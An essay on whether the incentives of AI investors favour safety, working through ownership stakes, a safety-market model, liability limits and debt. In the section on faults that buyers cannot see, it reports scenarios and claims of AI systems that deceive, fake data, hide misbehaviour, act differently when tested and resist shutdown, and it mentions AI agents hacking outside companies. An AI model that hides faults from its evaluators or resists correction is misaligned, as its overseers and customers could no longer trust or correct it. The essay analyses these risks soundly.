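# Do the financial incentives of AI investors favour safe advanced AI?

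## What AI investors own and when it pays

An AI investor is anyone with a financial claim on advanced artificial intelligence. This includes the founders, staff and early backers of the frontier AI companies, the firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general models. It also includes the cloud and chip companies that supply them, the banks and bondholders that lend for data centres, and savers who own a small share of these businesses through an index fund, often without having chosen to. All of them want a return. Some people conclude that investors must therefore want safe AI, since they would not profit from a machine that ruined them. Others think investors are the people most likely to push for the release of a dangerous technology. Which view is right depends a good deal on what each investor owns and what has to happen before it pays.

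Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan between $720bn and $740bn of capital spending in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Cash from their operations no longer covers their spending. In their most recent quarter, those four and Oracle spent $230.4bn, which was $31.8bn more than their operations generated (PYMNTS, *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 2026). Borrowing covers much of the difference. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, counted $680bn of new debt for advanced computing by October 2026, nearly a third of all investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies (reported in Schroeder, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, 2026). In November Anthropic raised more than $107bn by selling shares to the public and to a group of technology companies, at a valuation of around $1.5tn (WGCU, *Investors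 scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026).

### The kinds of claim

A share in a frontier AI company is the most direct claim, giving its holder part of the profit left after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes, for as long as the company lasts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's seven founders hold roughly 240 million shares each, worth about $20bn per founder at the offer price of $83. Each founder also sold some 3.4 million shares in the offering for about $280m in cash, which a later accident at the company would not reduce. The venture funds bought in at much lower prices. Menlo Ventures had invested about $1bn since 2023, and its stake was reportedly worth $14bn just before the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

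A share in a cloud company is a diluted version of the same claim. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, both in non-voting stock. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts those stakes at about 5% of Amazon's market value and about 4% of that of Alphabet, Google's parent. Every $100 of Amazon stock therefore includes about $5 of Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, points out that the two companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell rival AI. Amazon can therefore earn money from Anthropic's growth even in a year when Anthropic makes no profit.

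Chip makers are paid when they deliver the chips, while the data-centre firms that buy them earn the money back over contracts of several years, as Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion* (2026) shows with figures from the investment firm IO Fund. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, would therefore be nearly indifferent to whether its customers ever turn a profit if it had not started to invest in them. It committed $10bn to Anthropic's shares, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and it has kept the option to guarantee up to $125bn of outside financing for AI computing. Such investments are part of what people call circular financing, in which cloud and chip companies put money into smaller AI firms that spend it on the investors' own chips and computing capacity, as Mint's *AI stocks face correction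 risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) explains. One company can be shareholder, supplier, guarantor and competitor at once, and its interest in safety may differ from role to role.

Bondholders collect interest, get their money back on a fixed date, and are repaid before shareholders if the company fails. They receive the same interest however successful AI becomes, so their main concern is default. CoreWeave, a company that borrows to build data centres and rents them out, had $640m of interest expense in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2.6bn, and about $15bn of its debt falls due by 2028. Its lenders have a strong financial reason to care whether customers keep renting until then, but little financial reason to care about what happens in 2035. Some lenders to AI companies are not specialists. The Federal Reserve's list of those that may bear losses if the boom reverses includes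 mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and banks, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

Some AI investors hold convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price agreed in advance. Amazon put billions into Anthropic this way in 2023 and 2024. Its price was about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, so each dollar it lent bought between $16 and $40 of stock at the IPO offer price. As Anthropic succeeded, the notes rose in value, which increased what the company owed the investors who held them. Anthropic reported a pre-tax loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) attributes much of it to the rising value of these notes and similar instruments.

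Index funds buy every company in a list, usually in proportion to its size, so their managers cannot drop a company over a poor safety record. AI has delivered most of the gains in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, since the present bull market began four years ago, according to Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time* (2026). An ordinary retirement account therefore now depends heavily on AI. When a company borrows more, its weight in bond indices rises, and the funds that track them have to buy more of its debt. By September 2026 the big cloud companies made up about 3% of US investment-grade bond indices, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Hyperscaler bonds* (2026). A pension fund that holds a slice of nearly every listed company is a diversified owner. Unlike a founder, it also owns the airlines, banks and insurers that an AI accident might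 hit.

### Control and capture

Daily trading aside, a share is worth the profit that buyers expect the company to earn over its life, with later and less certain profits counting for less. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 today, and $100 due in thirty years is worth less than $6. Even so, most of Anthropic's price depends on future profits. At $1.5tn, the company is valued at roughly 46 times its annualised revenue in early 2026, and it made an operating loss of $693m in that half-year (or a profit of $1.6bn, on an adjusted measure in its prospectus). Its buyers are paying for something close to transformative AI, which would change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In its prospectus, Anthropic forecasts an effect greater than that of industrialisation.

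To earn such profits, the company needs control of its AI systems. They have to keep doing what owners and customers want, and people have to be able to correct them or shut them down. Control is lost when the systems act against their owners' wishes and nobody can correct them or shut them down any more. In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had hacked outside companies, which was a temporary failure of control. Anthropic's prospectus lists the possibility that people lose control of AI among the risks of buying its shares.

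The company also needs capture, which is the share of the value created by AI that its owners keep as profit. The rest goes to customers through low prices, to rivals, to suppliers, to workers or to the state, so a very useful technology can still earn its owners little. In 2025 Anthropic took in nearly $4.6bn of revenue and spent $7.33bn on computing alone, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. This may be normal for a young company that spends now to earn later, or it may be an early sign that chip makers and cloud firms will keep most of the money. One year's accounts are not enough to tell which.

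A rough formula holds the pieces together. Write *p* for the chance that control lasts, *V* for the value that controlled AI creates, and *s* for the share of it that owners capture. The owners can then expect about

*p* × *V* × *s*

while everyone else can expect about

*p* × *V* × (1 − *s*), minus the expected harm.

This treats the three quantities as independent, which they surely are not (a hurried race for a larger *s* might well lower *p*), but it is good enough to show where the two interests agree and where they conflict. Both sides gain when *p* or *V* rises, but their interests are opposed over *s*. The harm appears only in the second line, except where it makes the company lose customers or pay fines or damages.

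### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What investors receive | What happens to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled and captured | Shareholders earn large and lasting profits; lenders get their money back with interest | Very uncertain: better medicine and cheaper goods, or lost wages and a few owners with great power, or some of each |
| Controlled but not captured | Shares in AI companies do badly; chip makers keep what customers have already paid; weaker borrowers may default | Often the best case, with useful AI at low prices, although people can still misuse it |
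| Loss of control | At worst nothing, because the claims are worthless or nobody is left to collect on them | Damage that may be impossible to reverse, up to human extinction |
| AI that disappoints commercially | Heavy losses on shares and on loans to weaker borrowers | Possibly a recession and a credit squeeze, from which economies can recover |

The table's columns match most closely in the row for a severe loss of control, and the hopeful view of investors rests on that row. They match less consistently elsewhere. Customers would welcome an outcome that shareholders fear, in which AI works but competition wipes out profit margins. A commercial failure would hurt nearly everyone for a while, but some people would lose more, and for longer, than others. Schroeder reported that the Federal Reserve compared the current building boom to the broadband boom of the late 1990s. Telecom investors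 lost heavily when that boom ended, but the cables stayed in the ground and internet users had cheap capacity for years.

An invented example shows how much shareholders' interests can differ from everyone else's. Suppose a company is worth $1tn if it keeps both control and its profits, $100bn if it keeps control but rivals compete the profits away, and nothing after a loss of control. If five percentage points of probability move from the best outcome to loss of control, the shares lose $50bn of expected value. If they move to the outcome with fierce competition instead, the shares lose $45bn. A shareholder who looks only at the money should find these changes almost equally bad. The first is much worse for the rest of the world, because it raises the chance of catastrophe, while the second raises the chance of cheaper software.

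The $50bn is still a real incentive. A company in that position should be willing to pay nearly that much to remove the five-point risk. But the figure depends on the value of the company, not on the size of the catastrophe.

Externalities and limited liability help explain why. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't reflected in the price. If a criminal uses a rented AI model to shut down a hospital, the subscription fee doesn't account for the harm to patients. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much harm the company causes. Someone who bought $1,000 of Anthropic stock can lose at most $1,000, whether the company slowly fails or its models wreck a power grid.

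### Aligned for whom, until when, against what?

Safety spending is the money, computing power or staff time that a company uses, or the delay it accepts, to lower the chance of harm. An investor's incentives favour safety from a particular harm to the extent that the safety spending that maximises the value of her claim is close to what the public would choose if it understood the risk. Incentives can therefore favour safety to different degrees, and a single verdict on all investors is likely to be wrong about many of them.

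Incentives differ between investors. A founder with $20bn in one company loses nearly everything if it fails and gains enormously if it succeeds. A pension fund would lose little from one company's failure but might lose heavily from a shock to the whole economy. A chip maker receives much of its money before anyone knows how AI will turn out.

How long investors hold their shares also affects their incentives. Amazon has to hold its Anthropic shares for only six months to a year after the listing, while a 25-year-old who saves through an index fund will hold hers for four decades. If a shortcut raises profits for three years and causes a disaster in the tenth, investors who sell in between gain from it, unless buyers foresee the disaster and offer less.

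The financial incentive to prevent harm depends on the kind of harm. When a model deletes a customer's files, the customer complains and may leave, so the company has a commercial reason to fix the problem. That reason is weaker when the victim is not a customer, and it depends on courts, regulators and reputation. Job losses or a dangerous concentration of power could come from AI that works exactly as its owners wish. Extinction would kill investors along with everyone else, so they have the strongest personal reason to fear it, but no portfolio would let them profit from that fear.

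There are five positions in this debate. The most hopeful is that nobody will buy AI that nobody can control, so investors who seek profit will also seek control. Many argue instead that investors will spend too little on safety, because they can lose no more than they invested, while the harm to other people has no such limit. Others worry about competition, since even investors who want caution may find that a company that slows down loses customers to one that does not. Some critics grant that control may succeed but fear that obedient AI could enrich its owners while it displaces workers or concentrates power. The last position is that diversified investors ought to want restraint, because one AI company's recklessness would hurt the rest of their holdings.

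## The view that AI which cannot be controlled cannot be sold

On the most hopeful view of AI investors, companies must get their AI to do what people ask, because customers will leave if a model does something like delete their files. Researchers call this problem alignment, and some of them worked on it out of fear of disaster before there was a market for it. On this view, investors now pay for much the same work because it helps sell AI.

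Owners could also lose their own stake if AI escapes control, and insurance may not cover the loss. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The hopeful claim is that *p* and *V* in the formula *p* × *V* × *s* rise together, because AI that stays under control is worth more to customers. An owner who wants a large *V* will then work on *p* without being told to.

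### Safety as product quality

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a version of this view. He left OpenAI with six colleagues in 2020, partly because they thought it put commercial products ahead of safety, and then found that the two were more compatible than he had expected. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he argues that companies want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the world needs such models anyway to avoid disaster. In a draft of its prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, Anthropic says it believes in building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI, and "that the market will reward it".

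Amodei thinks this depends on which customers a company chooses. He told Kahn that a company that makes its money from consumers' attention has a reason to make its product addictive, while one that sells to businesses has a reason to make it dependable. "It's far better to pick a business model that's compatible with your values," he said in an interview that TechRadar quotes.

Some of Anthropic's safety methods are also product features. It trains its Claude models on a written list of principles, and it runs separate AI models that screen users' requests for attempts to get around Claude's restrictions. The screening that stops someone who wants help with a bioweapon also benefits a bank that worries about leaked secrets. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed his firm towards Anthropic because they felt its model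 was more secure.

Anthropic's customers may have chosen it for performance rather than safety, so its sales growth is uncertain support for this view. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, and that its sales reached $11.6bn in the second quarter of 2026, against $787m in the same quarter of 2025. Kahn, whose article does treat safety as a selling point, thinks Claude won businesses largely because it was better at the tasks they cared about, above all writing software. The drug maker Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time for compiling a clinical trial report from 12 weeks or more to about 10 minutes. Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, switched some of its office software to Claude because Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations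 better. Customers who chose Claude for its performance can also switch to a rival that performs better. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed it mostly to rivals whose models had become more useful in practice.

Anthropic is also an awkward test case because it is a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. Its founders would presumably spend something on safety even if no customer noticed. Amodei more or less admitted that they do when he said on a podcast that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself with its safety work, as Fortune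 (2025) reported. The work wouldn't make things harder if customers paid for all of it. Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, complains that the company uses the S-1 to play down its willingness to bear real costs for safety and treats alignment mostly as a routine matter, perhaps to look like a normal business.

"Safety" can mean different things to a salesperson and to someone who fears extinction. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that customers ask a basic question: "Does the model do what you asked it to do? Yes or no?" A system can do what the customer asks and still be dangerous to other people. Some customers also object to safety limits. CNA reports that Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its technology, and that the Defense Department then labelled the company a national security risk and barred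 it as a supplier.

So buyers seem to pay for reliability, though nobody has separated that payment from what they pay for raw ability. An economic model can help determine how much reliability they will pay for and whether the right company receives the money.

### Tsoy's model of a safety market

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a supply chain in which one provider supplies a language model to several firms that build products on it and compete for the same consumers. In the running example, the firms are travel agencies that all use the provider's chatbot, which sometimes gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. When that happens, the agency faces a fine or a damaged reputation, while the provider bears no direct loss. The provider still has an incentive to make the chatbot safer, because agencies will pay a higher fee for one that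 gets them into less trouble.

The moves come in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, measured by the number of training examples it collects (*n*).
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each agency chooses how many safety examples to add from its own data (*k*).
4. The agencies choose how much to sell, and consumer demand sets the prices.

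Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last move. The cost to an agency of each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^β, where *N* = *k* + *n*^ρ.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained chatbot, including any accidents that no training could prevent. The second term is the cost of preventable accidents. It starts at *b* and falls as a power of *N*, the effective amount of safety data, much as language models' errors have fallen with more training data. The exponent β measures how easily the chatbot learns. If β is ½, four times as much data halves the preventable cost, and a hundred times as much cuts it by 90%. Early examples therefore reduce the cost much more than later ones.

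The other exponent, ρ, lies between 0 and 1 and reflects that the provider's general data is less useful to travel agencies than their own data. If ρ is ½, 10,000 of the provider's examples help an agency as much as 100 of its own, but the provider's examples help every agency at once.

An agency adds data until the last example costs as much as it saves. If one example costs λ, and *A* is the profit that the agency loses when its unit cost rises by one, the agency aims for

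*N* = (β*bA* / λ)^(1/(1+β)).

The agency counts what the provider has done towards this target and supplies the rest. If the provider has already exceeded the target, it adds nothing.

Competition enters through *A*. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. That agency gains, but the agencies as a group gain nothing when a customer moves from one to another. Competition therefore leads each agency to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, even though they would all be richer if they agreed to be a little less safe.

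More rivals don't necessarily mean more safety, though, because each agency then has fewer sales and thinner margins, and so less to lose from an accident. Putting illustrative numbers into Tsoy's formulas shows both effects. The table assumes that β is ½ and that the agencies' products are halfway between unrelated and identical. It scales the amounts of data so that each of two rivals would aim for 100.

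| Competing agencies | Safety data each one aims for | Best for the industry's total profit | Best for firms' profits and consumers' gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 83 | 120 |
| 5 | 78 | 44 | 81 |
| 10 | 58 | 23 | 56 |

When there are ten agencies, each aims for two and a half times as much safety data as the industry would like, but little more than half as much as each would aim for if there were only two. The last column counts what consumers gain from buying the product but leaves out any harm from accidents that the firms don't pay for, so it may well understate what society wants.

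The provider's position is worse because bargaining gives it only a share of the gain from each deal. Suppose the share is half and the agencies pay a flat subscription. If better training would save the agencies $10m, the provider can expect to recover about $5m in higher fees. It will do the training if it costs $4m but not if it costs $7m, although the industry would gain in either case. When ρ is ½ and the agencies still add data of their own, a provider that keeps half the gain collects only about a quarter of the examples that would be best for the industry. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more examples, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has already chosen its training.

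This shortfall doesn't always make the product less safe. As long as the agencies add their own data, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, but five firms each collect data that one could have collected for all of them. The product becomes less safe once the agencies have stopped adding data and rely on the provider's training alone. Having many clients encourages the provider to invest because it earns a little more from each of them when it improves the chatbot, and it may end up doing all the safety work itself. Flat subscriptions also help. Tsoy finds that the provider earns less and invests less when agencies pay for each piece of text the chatbot handles.

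Tsoy also considers a market with several providers. A rival offer lowers the fees but leaves safety spending unchanged, because it improves the agencies' fallback without changing what extra safety is worth to them. For a shareholder in the provider, this means a smaller *s* and no change in safety. Clients that rely on a freely downloadable model generally end up with less safety training, since no provider does part of it for them. A minimum safety standard raises safety spending, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider charges the agencies more to cover it.

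Tsoy's analysis is theoretical and does not estimate how large any of the effects are in practice. It also explicitly excludes catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that decline steadily with more data. This restriction matters a great deal for the hopeful view. In the travel example, accidents happen often, and the firm that bears the cost of each one can trace it to the chatbot and pay for better training. A loss of control might happen only once, with no earlier losses to learn from. The model therefore gives a decent reason to expect fewer chatbots that hand out bad legal advice, but no similar reason to expect that companies will keep control of much more capable systems.

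### Faults that buyers cannot see

The most serious objection predates the market for AI agents. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that training could remove the faults people notice and leave others in place. Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) presents the same worry as a story about business, and the early parts of that story have held up fairly well.

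The story starts with companies whose customer service AI gives false information or insults people. This is embarrassing, so developers provoke the bad behaviour in training and penalise it until it becomes rare. Some people celebrate. They had feared that companies wouldn't invest in safety, but "it turns out that the market takes care of it". Years later, far more capable systems do research and trade in markets, and now and then one fakes its data or steals money. The developers respond the same way, and again the incidents become rare. But this time the training has taught the systems to avoid getting caught, so they misbehave only when they are likely to get away with it for good.

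Karnofsky compares the problem to that of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean but was in fact good at hiding his drug use. He also borrows Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no references and only an interview or work trial of her own design. Some applicants want to help her, some want to please her and some want to rob her, and the last two groups have every reason to interview well.

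An AI customer is in a milder version of the child's position. Suppose a developer can spend $1m on training that stops nearly all the bad behaviour its tests reveal, or $20m to find out why the behaviour arises and also remove the bad behaviour the tests miss. Both products get the same test results, and if customers can't tell them apart, a developer that spends $20m has to charge more for what looks like the same product or accept a lower profit. In Tsoy's formula, a fault that nobody has noticed adds nothing to *b*, so no client will pay to reduce it.

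Repeat business usually protects buyers from this sort of problem. A restaurant can hide a dirty kitchen for an evening, but not for long if its guests keep falling ill. The same protection works against an AI system that leaks a little data every month, but not against a fault that appears only once, when it is too late to correct.

There is now some evidence for this worry. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI models could become aware of an evaluation and change their behaviour, which would make their safety hard to judge, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article mentions reports of models that tried to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour during tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports that Anthropic also lists the possibility that models resist shutdown or manipulate information. A list of risk factors is weak evidence of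 how often these things happen, because a company that sells shares has good legal reasons to mention anything that might go wrong. Still, buyers and investors rely mainly on tests to judge an AI system before it is deployed, and a good result is less useful to them if the model behaves differently under test.

The best reply is that large failures usually follow smaller ones that are still costly. A system will deceive people clumsily before it can do so well, and at some point it will tell a client that its software passed a test the system never ran. The client will find out when the software breaks. Much of the expected revenue from AI lies in agents that do office work with little supervision, and a tendency to deceive is a commercial defect in that work. A developer that wants the revenue therefore has to deal with deception early, while mistakes still do little damage. In the summer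 of 2026, AI agents hacked outside companies, which could count as one of these smaller failures, and people certainly noticed.

Karnofsky accepts that there will be precursors, and his story has many of them. In one, an AI invents data to show that it has improved an algorithm and isn't caught for a while. The disagreement is about what companies do next. One of his characters points to a chart on which incidents fall towards zero as the systems get more powerful, and concludes that a large enough system will be safe. Another replies that the systems may just be getting better at not being caught, which would produce the same chart.

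Telling them apart would require interpretability research, the study of how the systems reach their decisions internally. It is hard to say whether investors would pay for enough of it. A breakthrough that makes a model cheaper to run affects the next quarter's accounts, while a better understanding of deception may never do so. But developers have already worked very hard on cost and performance, so alignment research may offer easier gains. Amodei's company invests in interpretability and says that businesses benefit from it, but for the reasons above it is hard to tell how much of that spending a purely commercial company would match.

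The precursor argument seems right about ordinary dishonesty, which costs customers money every time. It is much less convincing about a system that behaves well until it has a real chance to escape control, because its good behaviour earns money until then. The argument also depends on having time to respond to early failures. If each generation of models is far more capable than the last, a failure that costs $1m might come only a few product releases before one that nobody can undo.

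### Warning signs and safety companies

Some people who work on AI safety go further and argue that commercially useful safety work can make matters worse. Companies, voters and governments learn how dangerous AI is mainly from visible failures. After a bad incident, developers spend more on safety and politicians pay attention, but both relax when incidents are rare. Suppose a charity funds research that makes AI agents less likely to break into other companies' computers. Developers would probably have done that research themselves after the next embarrassing incident, so the charity has mostly replaced their work and saved them money. The public sees fewer incidents and asks for fewer rules, while any hidden faults remain.

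This argument weakens the reply about precursors, which relies on people learning about large failures from small ones. Customers pay developers to remove those small failures. This does no harm if developers fix the underlying cause, but if they train away the symptom, they also remove the evidence people would have learned from.

This argument does not justify tolerating accidents. Small failures hurt real people, and nobody knows whether the next one would lead to sensible regulation, panic or nothing at all. The argument also reverses once AI systems are strong enough to take control permanently. Until then, people can recover from a visible failure and learn from it. After that, they might not recover from the next one, and controls that catch misbehaviour inside the company become essential. Nobody can say with confidence when that point will come. The argument does support directing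 donations to safety work that customers have little reason to buy, such as research on hidden faults or on ways to verify an international treaty, rather than to work that developers will soon pay for anyway.

Others draw nearly the opposite conclusion and want more of AI safety to become a business, with companies selling testing, monitoring or protection to firms that use AI. Their model is cybersecurity, where companies such as CrowdStrike grew large by preventing breaches as these became more expensive, without relying on altruism. A business also learns quickly whether its product is useful, because customers stop paying when it isn't, whereas a research charity can work for years on something that only its donors value. Charities can also lose their funding suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, a large supporter of AI safety projects, collapsed in 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange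 whose founders had financed it.

However, customers pay to solve the problems they already have. A bank will buy a tool that stops its chatbot from leaking account numbers long before it buys one that checks AI models for a hidden tendency to seize power. Founders who set out to prevent catastrophe can end up selling the first kind of tool through a series of reasonable decisions. A testing company's clients may also prefer a favourable report to an accurate one, particularly if they can choose between several testers.

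Safety companies would do the most good if they could make hidden faults visible. If one of them developed a reliable test for deception that models could not recognise as a test and that buyers trusted, developers with poor scores would lose sales to those with better ones, much as the travel agencies lose customers over bad advice. A fault that used to cost the developer nothing would then enter *b*. But the test's buyers would have trouble checking that it works, for the same reason they have trouble checking the AI.

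## The view that investors bear too little of the harm

A company has good reason to protect what it owns, but it owns only a small part of what a bad enough accident could destroy. On this view, the owners of an AI company can understand the danger and spend money to prevent it, but still spend far too little, because most of the damage would fall on people who own no shares.

### How much safety the owners would buy

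Suppose a company is worth $1tn, and a catastrophe would destroy it and cost everyone else $20tn. The chance of this is 2%, and a safety measure that costs $10bn would cut it to 1%. The measure would reduce the owners' expected loss by $10bn, which only matches its cost, so they have no financial reason to care whether the company adopts it. But it would reduce the expected loss to society as a whole, which has $21tn at stake, by $210bn, far more than the measure costs.

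To put this generally, write *x* for safety spending, *q*(*x*) for the chance of catastrophe after that spending, *W* for the value of the company and *D* for the damage to everyone else. Owners who look only at the money choose *x* to minimise

*x* + *q*(*x*) × *W*

while society would minimise

*x* + *q*(*x*) × (*W* + *D*).

Both would keep spending on safety until the last dollar saves only a dollar. But *D* doesn't appear in the owners' calculation, so a company that could do $200tn of damage would spend no more on safety than an otherwise identical one that could do $20tn.

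Safety usually gets harder to buy as a company buys more of it. Suppose that each further $10bn halves whatever risk remains:

| Measure, at $10bn each | Chance of catastrophe | Gain to owners | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% to 1% | $10bn | $210bn |
| Second | 1% to 0.5% | $5bn | $105bn |
| Third | 0.5% to 0.25% | $2.5bn | $52.5bn |
| Fourth | 0.25% to 0.125% | $1.3bn | $26.3bn |
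| Fifth | 0.125% to 0.063% | $0.6bn | $13.1bn |
| Sixth | 0.063% to 0.031% | $0.3bn | $6.6bn |

Society would want the first five measures, but the owners would buy at most one, which would leave the risk sixteen times as high as society would choose.

A higher share price helps less than one might hope. Anthropic's shares opened at a price that valued the company at about $2tn (News, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026), but they had lost about half of their initial gain by the evening, according to WGCU. At $2tn, the owners in the example would gladly pay for the first measure and break even on the second, so doubling the company's value adds one measure.

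The formula implies that companies stop investing in safety too soon, and that they fall furthest short where outsiders would suffer most. Some safety investments still pay off for owners. A measure that did the same job for $5bn would earn them twice their money, and the travel agencies in Tsoy's model pay for a safer chatbot because they lose business when accidents happen. Marta Khomyn, a finance lecturer, overstates the argument in CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026) by writing that safety investments will have negative returns unless governments set standards.

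### When the company cannot pay

Liability law exists largely to close this gap. If a court makes the company pay for *D*, its owners have to take it into account. This fails when the harm is larger than the company's assets, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Such a company is called judgment-proof because it can't pay the full award.

A different accident might leave the $1tn company intact but do $3tn of harm to other people. If the same $10bn measure again cuts the chance from 2% to 1%, it now saves society an expected $30bn. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, but its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. The measure therefore saves them only 1% of $1tn, or $10bn, so they break even again.

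A weaker rule can work better here. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and a court would consider it reasonable to spend $10bn on a measure that saves $30bn. An owner who skips the measure faces a 2% chance of losing $1tn, or $20bn on average. An owner who adopts it pays $10bn and faces no liability. So a company that can't pay in full may still take proper care, if the court knows what proper care is and can check whether the company took it. Both conditions are hard to meet for research on systems that even their developers don't fully understand.

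Neither rule does anything in the original example. The catastrophe has already destroyed the company, and the court has nothing left to take.

There is evidence of this problem in other industries. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites strong findings from environmental liability, including a study of oil and gas drilling in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes. He also reports an opposing effect. Victims of a bankrupt company can't collect money it has already spent on precautions, so precautions are slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. In the $1tn example, this discount is about 1% of the measure's cost, or $100m, so it makes very little difference when disasters are rare.

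Trout also asked which AI companies would be unable to pay if they suddenly owed $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay. He thought several start-ups would probably go bankrupt, though Anthropic, then worth about $60bn, might not. His figures date from 2025. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic had $131bn on hand by October 2026 and could have paid the $20bn in cash.

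Trout concludes that judgment-proofness isn't the main problem with AI companies' incentives. He asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20bn in cash in case of an accident, and his intuition is that they wouldn't. Founders care about future profits, reputation and winning, and he thinks competition distorts their choices more than judgment-proofness does. This is persuasive for a $20bn accident. But he chose that figure because insurers could cover it, and the harm in the $1tn example is a thousand times larger, which is more than any company could pay.

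### Borrowed money and hopes of rescue

Debt gives shareholders a further reason to take risks, a problem Michael Jensen and William Meckling described in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). For example, a company might owe its lenders $60bn and have two plans. The careful plan would make the company worth $100bn for certain, while the rushed plan would make it worth either $160bn or $20bn, with equal chances.

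| | Careful plan | Rushed plan, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $100bn | $90bn |
| Lenders | $60bn | $40bn |
| Shareholders | $40bn | $50bn |

The rushed plan is worse overall, but shareholders prefer it because they keep everything above $60bn if it works, while the lenders take the loss if it doesn't. Debt also weakens shareholders' incentive to spend on safety. If lenders have a claim to $400bn of the $1tn company, the shareholders' stake is $600bn, and the $10bn safety measure saves them only $6bn. They should therefore vote against a measure they were indifferent to when the company had no debt.

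Jensen and Meckling expected lenders to foresee the gamble and ask for higher interest or for contract terms that restrict what the company may do. A lender could in principle insist on safety tests before a model's release, but it has no more reason than a shareholder to consider the harm to strangers.

The strength of this incentive in 2026 depends on who has borrowed. Khomyn puts AI companies' bond sales at about $466bn so far this year, more than four times last year's pace. The large cloud companies account for much of that, and their shares are worth so much more than their debts that shareholders have little to gain from a gamble at the lenders' expense. The incentive is stronger among data-centre builders, since nearly half of this year's $80bn of data-centre bonds carry a junk rating, but those firms mostly don't decide how carefully anyone trains a model. Khomyn adds that credit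 ratings are set for each borrower separately and don't account for the chance that a slump in demand for AI would hit all of them together. Shareholders at many companies would then have an incentive to gamble at the same time.

Anthropic has little ordinary debt, and Mowshowitz regards its convertible notes as effectively shares. But it has committed to spend about $895.4bn on computing and infrastructure, with about $70bn due within twelve months. A News compares this with revenue of $33.2bn for the first nine months of the year. For shareholders, these commitments work much like debt, because the company must pay whether or not its newest model is safe enough to sell. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default on its financing agreements.

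The strain is hypothetical for now, because the company had its $131bn even before the listing. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as safety requires and said that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that he also told CNBC he hopes to borrow in future. His promise is easiest to keep while the cash lasts. It would be much harder to keep if growth had stalled, the computing bills were due and a model that might restore sales had failed a safety test.

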